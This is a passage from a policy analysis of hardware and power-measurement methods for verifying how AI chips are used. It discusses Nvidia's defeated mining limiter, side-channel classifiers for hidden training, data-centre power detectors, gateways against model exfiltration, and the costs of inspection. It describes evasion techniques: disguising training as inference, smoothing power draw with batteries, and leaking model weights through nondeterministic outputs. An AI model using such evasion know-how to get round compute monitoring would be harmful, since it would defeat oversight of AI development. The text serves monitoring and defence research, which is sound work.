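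No such change is publicly known in an AI chip, so this is a judgement about risk. But spies have targeted manufacturers' keys before. In 2015, The Intercept reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American agencies had broken into Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to steal the cards' encryption keys in bulk. Gemalto said an intrusion had probably happened but denied that it had led to a massive theft of keys.

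Licensing keys would be an equally attractive target. In February 2022, hackers stole files from Nvidia and published some of them, including two certificates it had used to sign software. Both had expired, but criminals could still use them to make malware look like Nvidia software on Windows computers. A licensing authority would protect its main key better than a company protects old certificates, but Nvidia lost signing keys despite its wealth and strong interest in security.

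Tamper-resistant hardware cannot ensure that the verifier is honest. Nvidia sells the chips and also runs the service that checks them, so it has a financial reason to give a good customer the benefit of the doubt. Ten days after the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Huang told the Senate that he believed the firm had not diverted chips. He may sincerely disagree with the department, but the disagreement shows why a regulator would want to see the evidence itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could accredit independent auditors to do the checks, though no such system exists yet.

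O'Gara and colleagues cite a published method for checking location that still finds the right area when an attacker controls a certain share of the landmark servers. A single company or government running all the landmarks could defeat the method, so the landmarks would need different owners.

### What happened to Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners do with its GPUs. In early 2021, people were buying up gaming graphics cards to "mine" the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running repetitive calculations in return for new coins. Nvidia designed the GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, to detect this work and do it at about half speed. The company said a secure check involving the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

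Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a test driver that removed the mining limiter by mistake. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May 2021, Nvidia announced new versions of several cards with a limiter. By August, a mining program called NBMiner had recovered about 70 per cent of their full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Anyone could download these programs, so miners needed no special skill.

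The hackers who stole Nvidia's files in February 2022 also demanded that the company remove the limiter. Nvidia removed it that October, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining.

This is probably the closest real test of a usage restriction on GPUs, and the restriction held up poorly. Owners earned money every day by getting round the limit, and only a few of them had to work out how, since the rest could copy the method. The same would be true of a licence check that ran in a driver or in flawed firmware.

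But the limiter is a poor guide to how well a FLOP meter would resist attack. The limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation, much like the classifiers that try to tell AI training from other work, so miners could look for ways to avoid recognition. A FLOP meter would count every operation, whatever its purpose. Miners also didn't have to open a chip, so the episode provides no evidence about enclosures or embedded security blocks.

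Even a restriction that eventually fails can be useful for a while. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators stay in service for about three years. If attackers need a year to break each generation, and the maker fixes the flaw in the next one, the attackers have to start again each time. The limiter's first full bypass came about a year after Nvidia announced the revised cards, or about a third of an accelerator's assumed service life.

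### A console that held for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One resisted attackers for much longer. Microsoft sold tens of millions of these game consoles from November 2013. Owners could open them at home and had an obvious reason to run copied games. The designers made the opposite assumption to the one behind SEV-SNP. They treated the owner as the attacker and trusted nothing outside the main processor, as Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained in a 2019 talk.

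For more than a decade, nobody publicly showed how to take full control of the console, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen did so in 2026 with a physical attack on the original model. The flaw affects start-up code permanently fixed in the chip, so an update can't repair it.

The Xbox One shows that mass-produced hardware can withstand attacks by its owners for longer than an AI accelerator is likely to stay in use. It is weaker evidence about attacks by governments, because there was less to gain from breaking it. Free games are worth far less than unlimited use of 10,000 AI chips, and many of the console's games were also available on PCs. Microsoft also gave hobbyists an official way to run their own software, which removed one reason to break its security. A state laboratory had little reason to attack it, and would not have announced a success.

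### Which designs has anyone tried to break?

Much of the debate involves comparing products that researchers have attacked for years with designs that exist only on paper. An unbuilt design can look stronger simply because nobody has had the chance to break it.

| Design | Public tests against an attacker |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments on CPUs | Many; physical access has defeated the main Intel and AMD versions |
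| Nvidia's GPU confidential computing | Some independent study, with much of the design hidden from the researchers |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Users defeated it in practice |
| Timed location checks on AI chips | A working demonstration on H100s, with no reported attempt to cheat |
| Secure FLOP meter inside a GPU | None; no public prototype |
| Embedded security blocks | None; nobody has made them |
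| FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure | None as a complete system |

Some parts, such as secure enclosures, have been tested in other settings. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that anti-tamper techniques have had little testing on high-performance AI chips, which differ from smartcards in heat, speed and packaging. They suggest starting with programmable chips called FPGAs if AI chipmakers won't cooperate.

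### How two expert studies judge robustness

O'Gara and colleagues sort adversaries by how much they will spend on an attack and how much they want to avoid discovery. A "minimally adversarial" chip holder spends little and strongly wants to avoid discovery. A "covertly adversarial" holder spends a lot but still wants to keep the attack secret. An "openly adversarial" holder spends heavily and doesn't mind being discovered. The researchers think accounting would need unusually reliable protection, because successful cheating could bring a large commercial or military advantage.

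The setting can matter more than the size of the attacker's budget. A Malaysian cloud company that could lose its licence is probably minimally adversarial. A government hiding work at a site that treaty inspectors visit is covertly adversarial, but the same government can be openly adversarial with smuggled chips in a building that no inspector knows about. A seal that could deter it at the inspected site would be useless in the hidden building.

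They also warn that attacks are getting easier. Electron microscopes and focused ion beams are becoming cheaper, and machine learning helps attackers interpret physical side channels, such as a chip's changing power use. Some restrictions would fail after only a few breaches. If a rule limited how many chips could work together, for example, the holder might need to compromise only a handful to pass results between supposedly separate clusters.

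Ansari sorts adversaries by their abilities. Commercial firms would mostly look for weaknesses in software, such as badly protected firmware, or disguise their work. In principle, signed firmware and secure boot can counter much of this. Well-funded non-state groups could also analyse a chip's power use or disturb its power supply with equipment that anyone can buy. Only states would have laboratories able to rewire circuits inside a chip, and Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips one by one economically implausible even for them.

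The paper concludes that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and other groups, and leaves evidence when a state attacks its own chips. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty with inspections, but not for smuggled chips.

Neither study involved any testing. O'Gara and colleagues developed their views from a workshop in August 2024, and Ansari's ratings are one author's assessment of the published literature, without a formal survey of experts. In arguing that state attacks don't scale, Ansari also assumes that breaking one chip doesn't make the others easier to break.

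### Ratings by adversary

The ratings below are also judgements. They assume that makers build each function as its designers propose, with a signed FLOP total and a licence check in hardware. "Good" means that defeating the function takes skills the adversary normally lacks, "fair" means that defeating it is possible but costly or risky, and "weak" means that the adversary can defeat it with their usual means.

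| Function | Broker | Commercial user | State-backed organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Good once the chip is online, weak in transit | Fair | Weak for a few chips, uncertain for thousands |
| Measuring | Rarely matters, since brokers seldom run chips | Fair; weak if it can split the work | Weak for a few chips, uncertain for thousands |
| Reporting | Good against forgery, weak against silence | Fair against forgery, weak against silence | Weak |
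| Disabling | Good, unless someone sells a bypass | Fair | Weak for a few chips, uncertain for thousands |

With today's products, measuring usage would be weak against all three, because Nvidia's usage figures appear to be unsigned. Disabling would get no rating, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have no usage licence for an attacker to defeat.

The "good" ratings for brokers may not last, because someone more skilled could give brokers a tool that defeats the protections. Most miners couldn't have defeated Nvidia's limiter on their own, but they were able to once somebody gave them a program that did it.

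It is uncertain at best whether the protections would hold against a state with thousands of chips. TEE.fail shows that extracting keys from a server can be cheap, but its target was the CPU. Ansari's view that attacks on the insides of chips won't scale seems plausible for the embedded blocks, because they spread the protection over thousands of places. It is less persuasive for a single meter or guarantee processor, because a laboratory could concentrate on that one component and practise on as many smuggled chips as it was willing to destroy.

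## Can measurements from outside the chip check its reports?

A GPU draws current whenever it does arithmetic, regardless of what the software on its server reports. A verifier can therefore clamp a probe around the power cable and get a record that the chip's holder can't edit. The holder can still disguise forbidden work as permitted work by changing what the chip does, but this usually makes the forbidden work slower or less efficient. Unlike most proposals for counting FLOP inside the chip, probes don't require a new chip design.

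Researchers have tested this on single GPUs and simulated it for a whole data centre. Others have designed a similar check for network traffic.

### What training looks like on a power cable

Training repeats three steps: the model processes some data, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and a program called the optimizer adjusts the parameters. Inference, which means running a finished model, involves only the first. The optimizer's update is the easiest part of training to recognise, because the GPU spends most of that step waiting for memory and so draws less power.

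In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern on one Nvidia H200. They used a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, to take ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 930 genuine traces, covering 25 non-AI jobs and 17 language models, with each model doing inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training examples.

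The 95 per cent accuracy that Ansari cites for earlier classifiers was measured on workloads that nobody was trying to disguise. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), those classifiers used data from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) explains that researchers created the examples by running and labelling ten common neural networks themselves. Several researchers have since tested classifiers on disguised training.

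### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp changed training in four ways to make it look like inference and recorded another 680 traces. The table gives 95 per cent intervals, across the 17 models, for the share of disguised training that their classifier caught.

| Disguise | Classifier trained without disguises | Classifier trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Split the optimizer's update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
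| Throttle the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mix training steps with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mix small partial updates with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The last disguise uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model. Its updates are so short that inference fills most of the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during each update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the method would detect new ones. LoRA is also poorly suited to training a large new model from scratch, so this disguise is probably not a verifier's greatest concern, even though it is the hardest to detect.

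The disguises reduce training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run that normally takes a month would take between six weeks and a little over three months. That delay might deter a commercial user, but it might not deter a state-backed organisation.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested many more disguises, from 20 families, on nine GPU models. Their classifier, which used one reading a second from the chips' own sensors, was 98.2 per cent accurate overall but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised work. The results assume that the holder can't falsify the readings, which today's chips don't guarantee.

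Rahman and Tajdari's study is still useful for judging how well a classifier transfers between chips. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip model and tested on another stayed above 90 per cent accuracy, but classifiers trained on consumer cards often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. Current probes may transfer about as well, but both probe experiments described here used an H200 NVL.

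### Checking against a declaration

Such a classifier needs examples of training workloads, and it may miss a disguise that its designers didn't foresee. The verifier could instead learn what the declared work looks like and investigate everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings.

Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The model scores each five-second window of current by how unusual it looks. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that 5 per cent of their windows scored above it.

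Kimpson then disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference on the GPU, running it alongside inference using spare capacity, varying the timing of its steps, padding the steps, and running it under a lower power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing disguised training, although the model had never been given an example of training.

Kimpson set the continuous monitor to raise an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. On the test day, training hidden among inference ran in 188 episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when training began. Kimpson counted those as caught only if the alarm had been mostly off in the gaps between episodes.

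An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor signaled an alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update. The operator may have an innocent explanation, so Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

The margin was also thin, with a threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 in the hardest training run. A few windows of declared text generation scored higher than that. Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA or let an attacker study the detector and adjust the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier through five rounds of attack and improvement. Some of the attacks were designed with knowledge of earlier versions, and the 43 per cent result came from one of those attacks. An attacker who could practise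 against Kimpson's monitor might also evade it.

### When the record of declared work is wrong

The verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chip, so a mistake or a dishonest operator can spoil the record. Kimpson tested both possibilities.

| Record of declared work | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Monitor catches all 188 episodes | One alarm, while idle |
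| Contains only text generation | Monitor still flags it | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Model fitted to text generation only, but idle time also helps set the threshold | Monitor misses all 188 episodes | No alarms |
| Includes 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | Monitor misses the hardest run | No extra alarms |
| Includes about four minutes of training in the model's recordings | Monitor misses full fine-tuning but catches LoRA | No extra alarms |

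If a kind of declared work is missing from the record, the monitor raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. Setting the threshold too high is more dangerous because the monitor stays quiet. A model trained only on measurements of text generation scored idle time as highly unusual, so including idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold raised it above the scores of real training.

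An operator could cause the same failure on purpose. The threshold recordings lasted about 28 minutes, and 90 seconds of training in them was enough to hide the hardest run. So an inspector would have to watch the recording and make sure the operator ran nothing else.

Inspectors could also test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This would have exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But after the 90 seconds of secret training, the monitor would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, even though it missed the disguised run completely. Inspectors would therefore need to test with work that resembles what a cheater would do, which again requires them to predict disguises to some extent.

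When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's approach to the same recordings, the version trained on disguises labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The version trained without them mostly accepted prompt reading but missed the hardest run. The comparison is rough, because Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and the rebuilt classifiers were less accurate than the originals. But a classifier can fail on lawful work it has never encountered, so a good record is still needed.

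### From one GPU to a data centre

Kimpson's GPU ran a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A commercial data centre might serve dozens of much larger models on thousands of chips, and the verifier would have to record each kind of work. Nobody knows how quickly that task would grow.

The number of false alarms would grow too. If each of 10,000 GPUs raised one alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 1,100 an hour. It could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should affect many chips together. But an innocent change to the software on every server might also affect many chips together.

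The false-alarm rate for a busy chip could be higher. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours, and the monitor watched declared text generation for only 28 minutes. It raised no alarms in that time, but so short a test is consistent with as many as six an hour. When the monitor used a record made on a single day, it also flagged 29 per cent of the same text generation on other days. Recording over several days fixed this, but the recordings of text generation spanned only five days, so they give no evidence about drift over months.

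A single meter on the building's power supply would replace thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this approach in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large training runs, the GPUs compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second. Power drops by around 30 per cent during each exchange, so the building's total rises and falls regularly.

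The rhythm drifts because one slow or overheated GPU delays all the others. The detector, borrowed from sonar, divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the strong frequencies in each. It looks for a frequency that lasts from piece to piece and changes only slowly. In the simulation, inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of customer requests keeps changing.

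When no one tried to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter had to take only two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only large random changes in the amount of work per step were effective. The strongest version hid 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but in a small experiment it took 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

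A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day from one building. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, which reduced the chance of a false alarm over a whole day to about 0.1 per cent. They still caught 87 per cent of the runs using the strongest disguise within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught the runs they missed, with few exceptions.

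In theory, the false-alarm rate stays low however long the verifier watches, assuming that false alarms in different windows are unrelated. But a real building's background load could cause the same error for weeks. Lawful work, such as processing documents in large batches, might also have a rhythm that causes false alarms.

All the building's power data came from a model. The authors created the part describing inference themselves and had not checked it against measurements from real data centres. They also didn't model an operator who installs batteries that charge during each lull and discharge during each burst, which would hide the rhythm without slowing the training. Grid operators already want data centres to smooth their power use, so such batteries might not look suspicious. The verifier could move its meter to the chips' side of the batteries, but if the batteries were inside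 the racks, it would again need many meters.

### How much work could a power reading miss?

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation a chip has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports tests on Nvidia A100s in which the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the number format and the values being processed. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

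An operator can exploit this by doing the declared work with numbers that take little energy to multiply, and spending the energy saved on hidden work. The total then looks like an honest run with more demanding numbers. The paper limits the hidden work to the smaller of two amounts:

*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *r*ₕ + *b*  and  2 × (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the declared work as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The energy per operation is between *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the declared work and at least *r*ₕ for hidden work. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't computing. The other limit is the time left on the chip, doubled because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

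The worst case is a chip that declares 42 per cent of its capacity. With hidden work at 0.51 picojoules per operation and *b* at 0.26, the energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16. The power reading therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

Any single run may fall short of that limit, because the calculation assumes the cheater has every advantage at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The figure of 0.51 picojoules also comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. Operations in a real language-model layer use at least 2.53 picojoules each, and putting that into the formula lowers the limit to about 0.4.

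The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier also repeats the declared work on its own hardware, knows the chip's clock speed, and makes some further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power. But no deployable method can check the clock speed from outside yet, and repeating the work helps very little if the clock speed is unknown.

A power meter therefore can't replace a FLOP counter, but it can expose a grossly false report. An idle A100 drew 63 to 96 watts in these tests, while Kimpson and colleagues measured about 370 watts during training. A reading near 370 watts would be strong evidence against a report that the chip was idle.

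### Recording what enters and leaves

The device that Cankaya and colleagues would place on a data centre's outside cables, which they call a gateway, so far exists only as a design and a software simulation. It would work like this:

1. The gateway overwrites spare fields in the headers of passing messages and sends the messages on at fixed times, so that an operator can't hide data in either.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
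3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks for the matching data. The operator sends it to a secure computing facility, without showing it to the verifier.
4. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes, then repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same outputs.

The verifier would need to check only a random sample of the records. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time.

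Neither side would have to trust a processor controlled by the other. The verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes. This processor might leak the operator's secrets, so a glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The processor could also send information through the timing of the hashes, so the operator has its own device to space them evenly. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't altered the hashes.

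Both sides contribute to the random values for the message headers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

The largest remaining gap is in the answers that AI models send to customers. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). A data centre with 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

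Software that gives exactly the same result every time would close most of this gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The authors expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and they want specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

### Why the verifier needs access to the site

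Somebody has to clamp the current probe around a cable inside the server, protect it from interference and record the declared work. The gateway must control every cable leaving the building. An operator that wants to keep its licence could agree to these conditions in order to buy chips, but a smuggler would not.

Measurements from farther away are much less informative. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which a power company would notice but could not distinguish from other large loads by size alone. The operator can also generate its own electricity. The heavy traffic between GPUs during training stays inside the building, where an outside observer can't intercept it. A fast meter on the supply line might detect the repeating power pattern of training, but the verifier would first have to know which building to measure.

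These methods are therefore mainly useful against some kinds of misuse of chips that have not been moved. If a Malaysian cloud company declared that its chips were running inference but let a customer train a model on them, a probe could reveal the change. It would not detect a forbidden customer who ran only the declared kind of inference, because the current would look the same as a lawful customer's.

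## How much protection is enough, and how long would it take to deploy?

Physical protection is enough if an attack costs more than it is worth. Avellar and Grunewald judge export checks in the same way, and consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still get past it. Whether an attack is worth its cost depends heavily on how many chips the attacker wants to unlock.

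### The cost of an attack

An attacker pays some costs only once, such as finding a flaw, buying equipment and ruining a few chips while practising. Call this fixed sum *F*. Other costs recur with every chip, such as a technician's time to open it and extract its key. Call these *v*. If the attacker wants *N* chips, the cost per chip is

*F* / *N* + *v*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fixed cost *F* is $5 million and the cost per chip *v* is $2,000. An attacker then pays $50,000 + $2,000 = $52,000 per chip for 100 chips, but $500 + $2,000 = $2,500 per chip for 10,000.

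The table compares this with two other designs, also with invented figures.

| Design | *F* | *v* | Cost per chip for 100 chips | For 1,000 | For 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip is fairly easy to open | $5 million | $2,000 | $52,000 | $7,000 | $2,500 |
| Each chip is hard to open | $5 million | $40,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | $40,500 |
| One well-guarded secret opens every chip | $50 million | $0 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

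The shared secret gives the best protection against someone who wants 100 chips but poor protection against someone who wants 10,000, even though it costs ten times as much to steal. The protection is weaker still if the thief sells the secret, because *N* then includes every chip that any buyer unlocks. By one estimate, smugglers took 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the secret unlocked that many chips, the $50 million cost of stealing it would come to about $110 per chip.

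Designers should therefore keep *v* high, for example by giving each chip its own key, and avoid any single secret that would compromise every chip. Nvidia's mining limiter had a *v* close to zero, since each further miner only had to download a program. Petrie's embedded blocks are meant to make *v* very high, but the key that signs the licences is still a shared secret, so he wants different keys for different batches of chips.

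Chip prices give a rough idea of what an attack could be worth. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, an attack costing $2,500 per chip adds 8 per cent to the buyer's bill, while one costing $52,000 nearly triples it. If unlocking a chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker, attacking the first design in the table pays off for anyone with about 180 chips or more, but attacking the second does not pay off at any number of chips.

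A broker gains only the premium that a forbidden buyer will pay over the market price. The values given in the New York and Texas prosecutions are for whole shipments, so they don't show the mark-up per chip. If C4ADS's figure reflects what the institutes paid, it already includes any premium. If the premium were 50 per cent of a $30,000 price, or $15,000, a broker would need to sell about 385 chips to recover the cost of breaking the first design. A military laboratory might value a chip at far more than its market price, so this calculation hardly applies to such a buyer.

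A tamper response that destroys the chip raises *v* considerably. If one attempt in ten ruins a $30,000 chip, the $2,000 attack costs about $5,600 for each chip that survives. If half the attempts ruin the chip, it costs $34,000. Slow attacks also leave less time to use the chips. If each chip takes a technician one day, 40 technicians would need about a year to unlock 10,000, and the last chips would have lost roughly a third of a three-year service life.

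Nobody has good empirical figures to put into the formula. The $1,000 often quoted for TEE.fail paid for reusable equipment, so it belongs mostly to *F*. It leaves out the researchers' time and the hours needed for each further server. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in the hardware security of today's AI chips. The prize would help makers fix the weaknesses and provide some evidence of what an attack costs.

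### What an inspector can find in a sample

Tamper evidence can deter an operator at a known site even if *v* is low, because the operator risks losing much more than the cost of the attack. An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. If a share *p* of a large fleet has been altered and the inspector checks *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

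If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered, checking 100 gives an inspector a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 checks whether the operator has 50,000 chips or a million.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and would lose the use of all of them if caught. If it alters 100 chips and the inspector checks 100 of the 10,000, the operator has a 63 per cent chance of losing $300 million. The expected loss is about $190 million, or $1.9 million per altered chip, far more than the attack would cost in any of the designs above.

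Small amounts of tampering are much harder to find. If only 0.1 per cent of the chips have been altered, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs with eight altered, a check of 300 would miss all eight nearly 98 per cent of the time.

The arithmetic also requires three conditions:

- **Access.** The inspector must be able to reach any chip in the fleet. An operator who can declare one room off limits will put the altered chips there.
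- **A random sample.** The inspector, not the operator, must choose the chips, and must choose them individually. Suppose all the altered chips are in one of 100 racks, each with 72 GPUs. An inspector who saves time by opening four racks checks 288 chips, but has only a 4 per cent chance of opening the right one.
- **Visible alteration.** If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance doubles to about 600. An attack that leaves no trace would escape any number of checks.

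The inspector also needs a list of the chips that should be at the site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings record what an exporter has shipped over time, not what a site holds now. General record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres in one special export programme must keep them and report twice a year. Without a list, the operator could leave altered chips out of the fleet that the inspector samples.

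Repeated visits help if the damage from tampering stays visible. If 1 per cent of the fleet had been tampered with, four visits of 100 checks each would have about a 98 per cent chance of detecting it.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Ansari compares this approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It can't make diversion impossible, but it tries to make detection likely.

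Nuclear material accounting is a useful comparison because advanced chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, can be counted, and come from a small number of expensive facilities. Fewer than two dozen plants made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023. A registry that tracked every chip from one of these plants until it was destroyed would work in much the same way.

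Suppose the plants have produced a million registered chips and inspectors can account for 970,000. The verifier knows that 30,000 are missing, which is valuable, but not where they are. Owners would also need to prove that they had destroyed the chips they reported as scrapped, because a dishonest owner could use false reports to hide diversion. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a million chips would produce 4,500 scrapped chips a year.

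The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for chips nobody can find. Border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, as Ansari notes, but a GPU in a box looks much like other electronics. Inspectors need to know which building to visit before they can sample the chips or examine the seals.

Chip inspectors who visited only registered data centres could repeat a mistake the IAEA made in Iraq. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency's reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider a wide range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

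Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres separately from checks on known ones. They suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and work by intelligence agencies. These methods need no new chips, and a site with thousands of GPUs needs builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk. But their effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it offers little help in finding a single smuggled server.

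The IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't shut down their reactors remotely. An American licence that disables a chip in Malaysia would give the verifier more power than nuclear inspectors have. Ansari adds that nuclear institutions took decades to build, and that someone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium. Recovering the chips after a violation would not undo the training done on them.

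### How long new hardware would take

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the security features. Most of the difficulty lies in protecting chips against physical tampering. Citing the same authors, Ansari says the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough, which gives a total of five and a half to eight years.

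Petrie and Aarne made a somewhat different estimate in 2025. They allow one to four years to add the changes to all leading chip designs. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development.

| Estimate | Development | Replacement | Total | If work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
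| CNAS, with the deployment time Ansari cites | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |

The similar totals are weaker confirmation than they seem, because Aarne helped write both studies. Petrie and Aarne also call their estimate of development time rough, since Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules.

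Replacement is fast in these estimates mainly because the industry keeps adding capacity. If total computing power doubles every year, today's chips will provide only an eighth of it after three years, even if none are discarded. If it grows by half each year instead, they will still provide about 30 per cent. Petrie and Aarne warn that replacement would take longer than they estimate if growth slowed. Chips that are too old for the leading laboratories can also still be useful to a military unit or a smaller AI company.

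The flexHEG proposal aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build many of their data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for years afterwards. Ansari found no complete prototype in April 2026, so that target now looks unachievable.

Ansari also worries that governments may lose the power to impose new hardware. Today they can influence nearly all advanced chips through a few manufacturers, but China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. This influence erodes by about 2032 in the paper's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in its optimistic one. By the estimates in the table, work begun in December 2026 would finish in time in the optimistic scenario but might not in the pessimistic one. These dates are scenarios, and Ansari reports disagreement about how far behind Chinese chipmakers are. Even so, a government that expects to need a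 hardware meter in the 2030s would have to order it before then.

### What can be done for chips already sold

Existing chips will make up much of the stock for years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timed location checks could start within about a year. Petrie and Aarne think it may also be possible to fit existing chips with secure enclosures, and with capacitors that destroy a chip when someone tampers with it. They describe several other ways to monitor or restrict chips already in use.

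A firmware update could add a meter or a licence check without anyone opening the machine. Updating the GPU itself needs its maker's cooperation, but other companies make some of the components around it and could update those themselves. However, the holder has to install the update, and an update can't add physical protection that the hardware lacks.

A separate device could plug into a spare slot in the server. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72 racks have eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. A device in one of these slots could perhaps read the GPU's memory directly, but the data would pass through several other components, and a skilled attacker could falsify it. Nvidia's confidential mode also blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory this way, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

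Many servers have a small plug-in management module that already receives some information about the server's power use. Operators could replace this module with a trusted version relatively easily, because they would not have to change the motherboard. But the module is not on the main data path to the GPU, so it is easier to deceive than an interlock in the network controller.

Baker and colleagues also think external devices are probably the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, and they warn that some insecure chips may have to be replaced. All of these measures require access to the machine. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept them as a condition of buying its next chips, but the owner of a smuggled cluster has no reason to.

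CNAS recommends introducing protection in stages, starting with firmware licences, followed by tamper-evident chips for places that inspectors can visit and more tamper-resistant hardware in later generations. The United States could approve exports to riskier destinations as the chips became more secure.

### Would software do?

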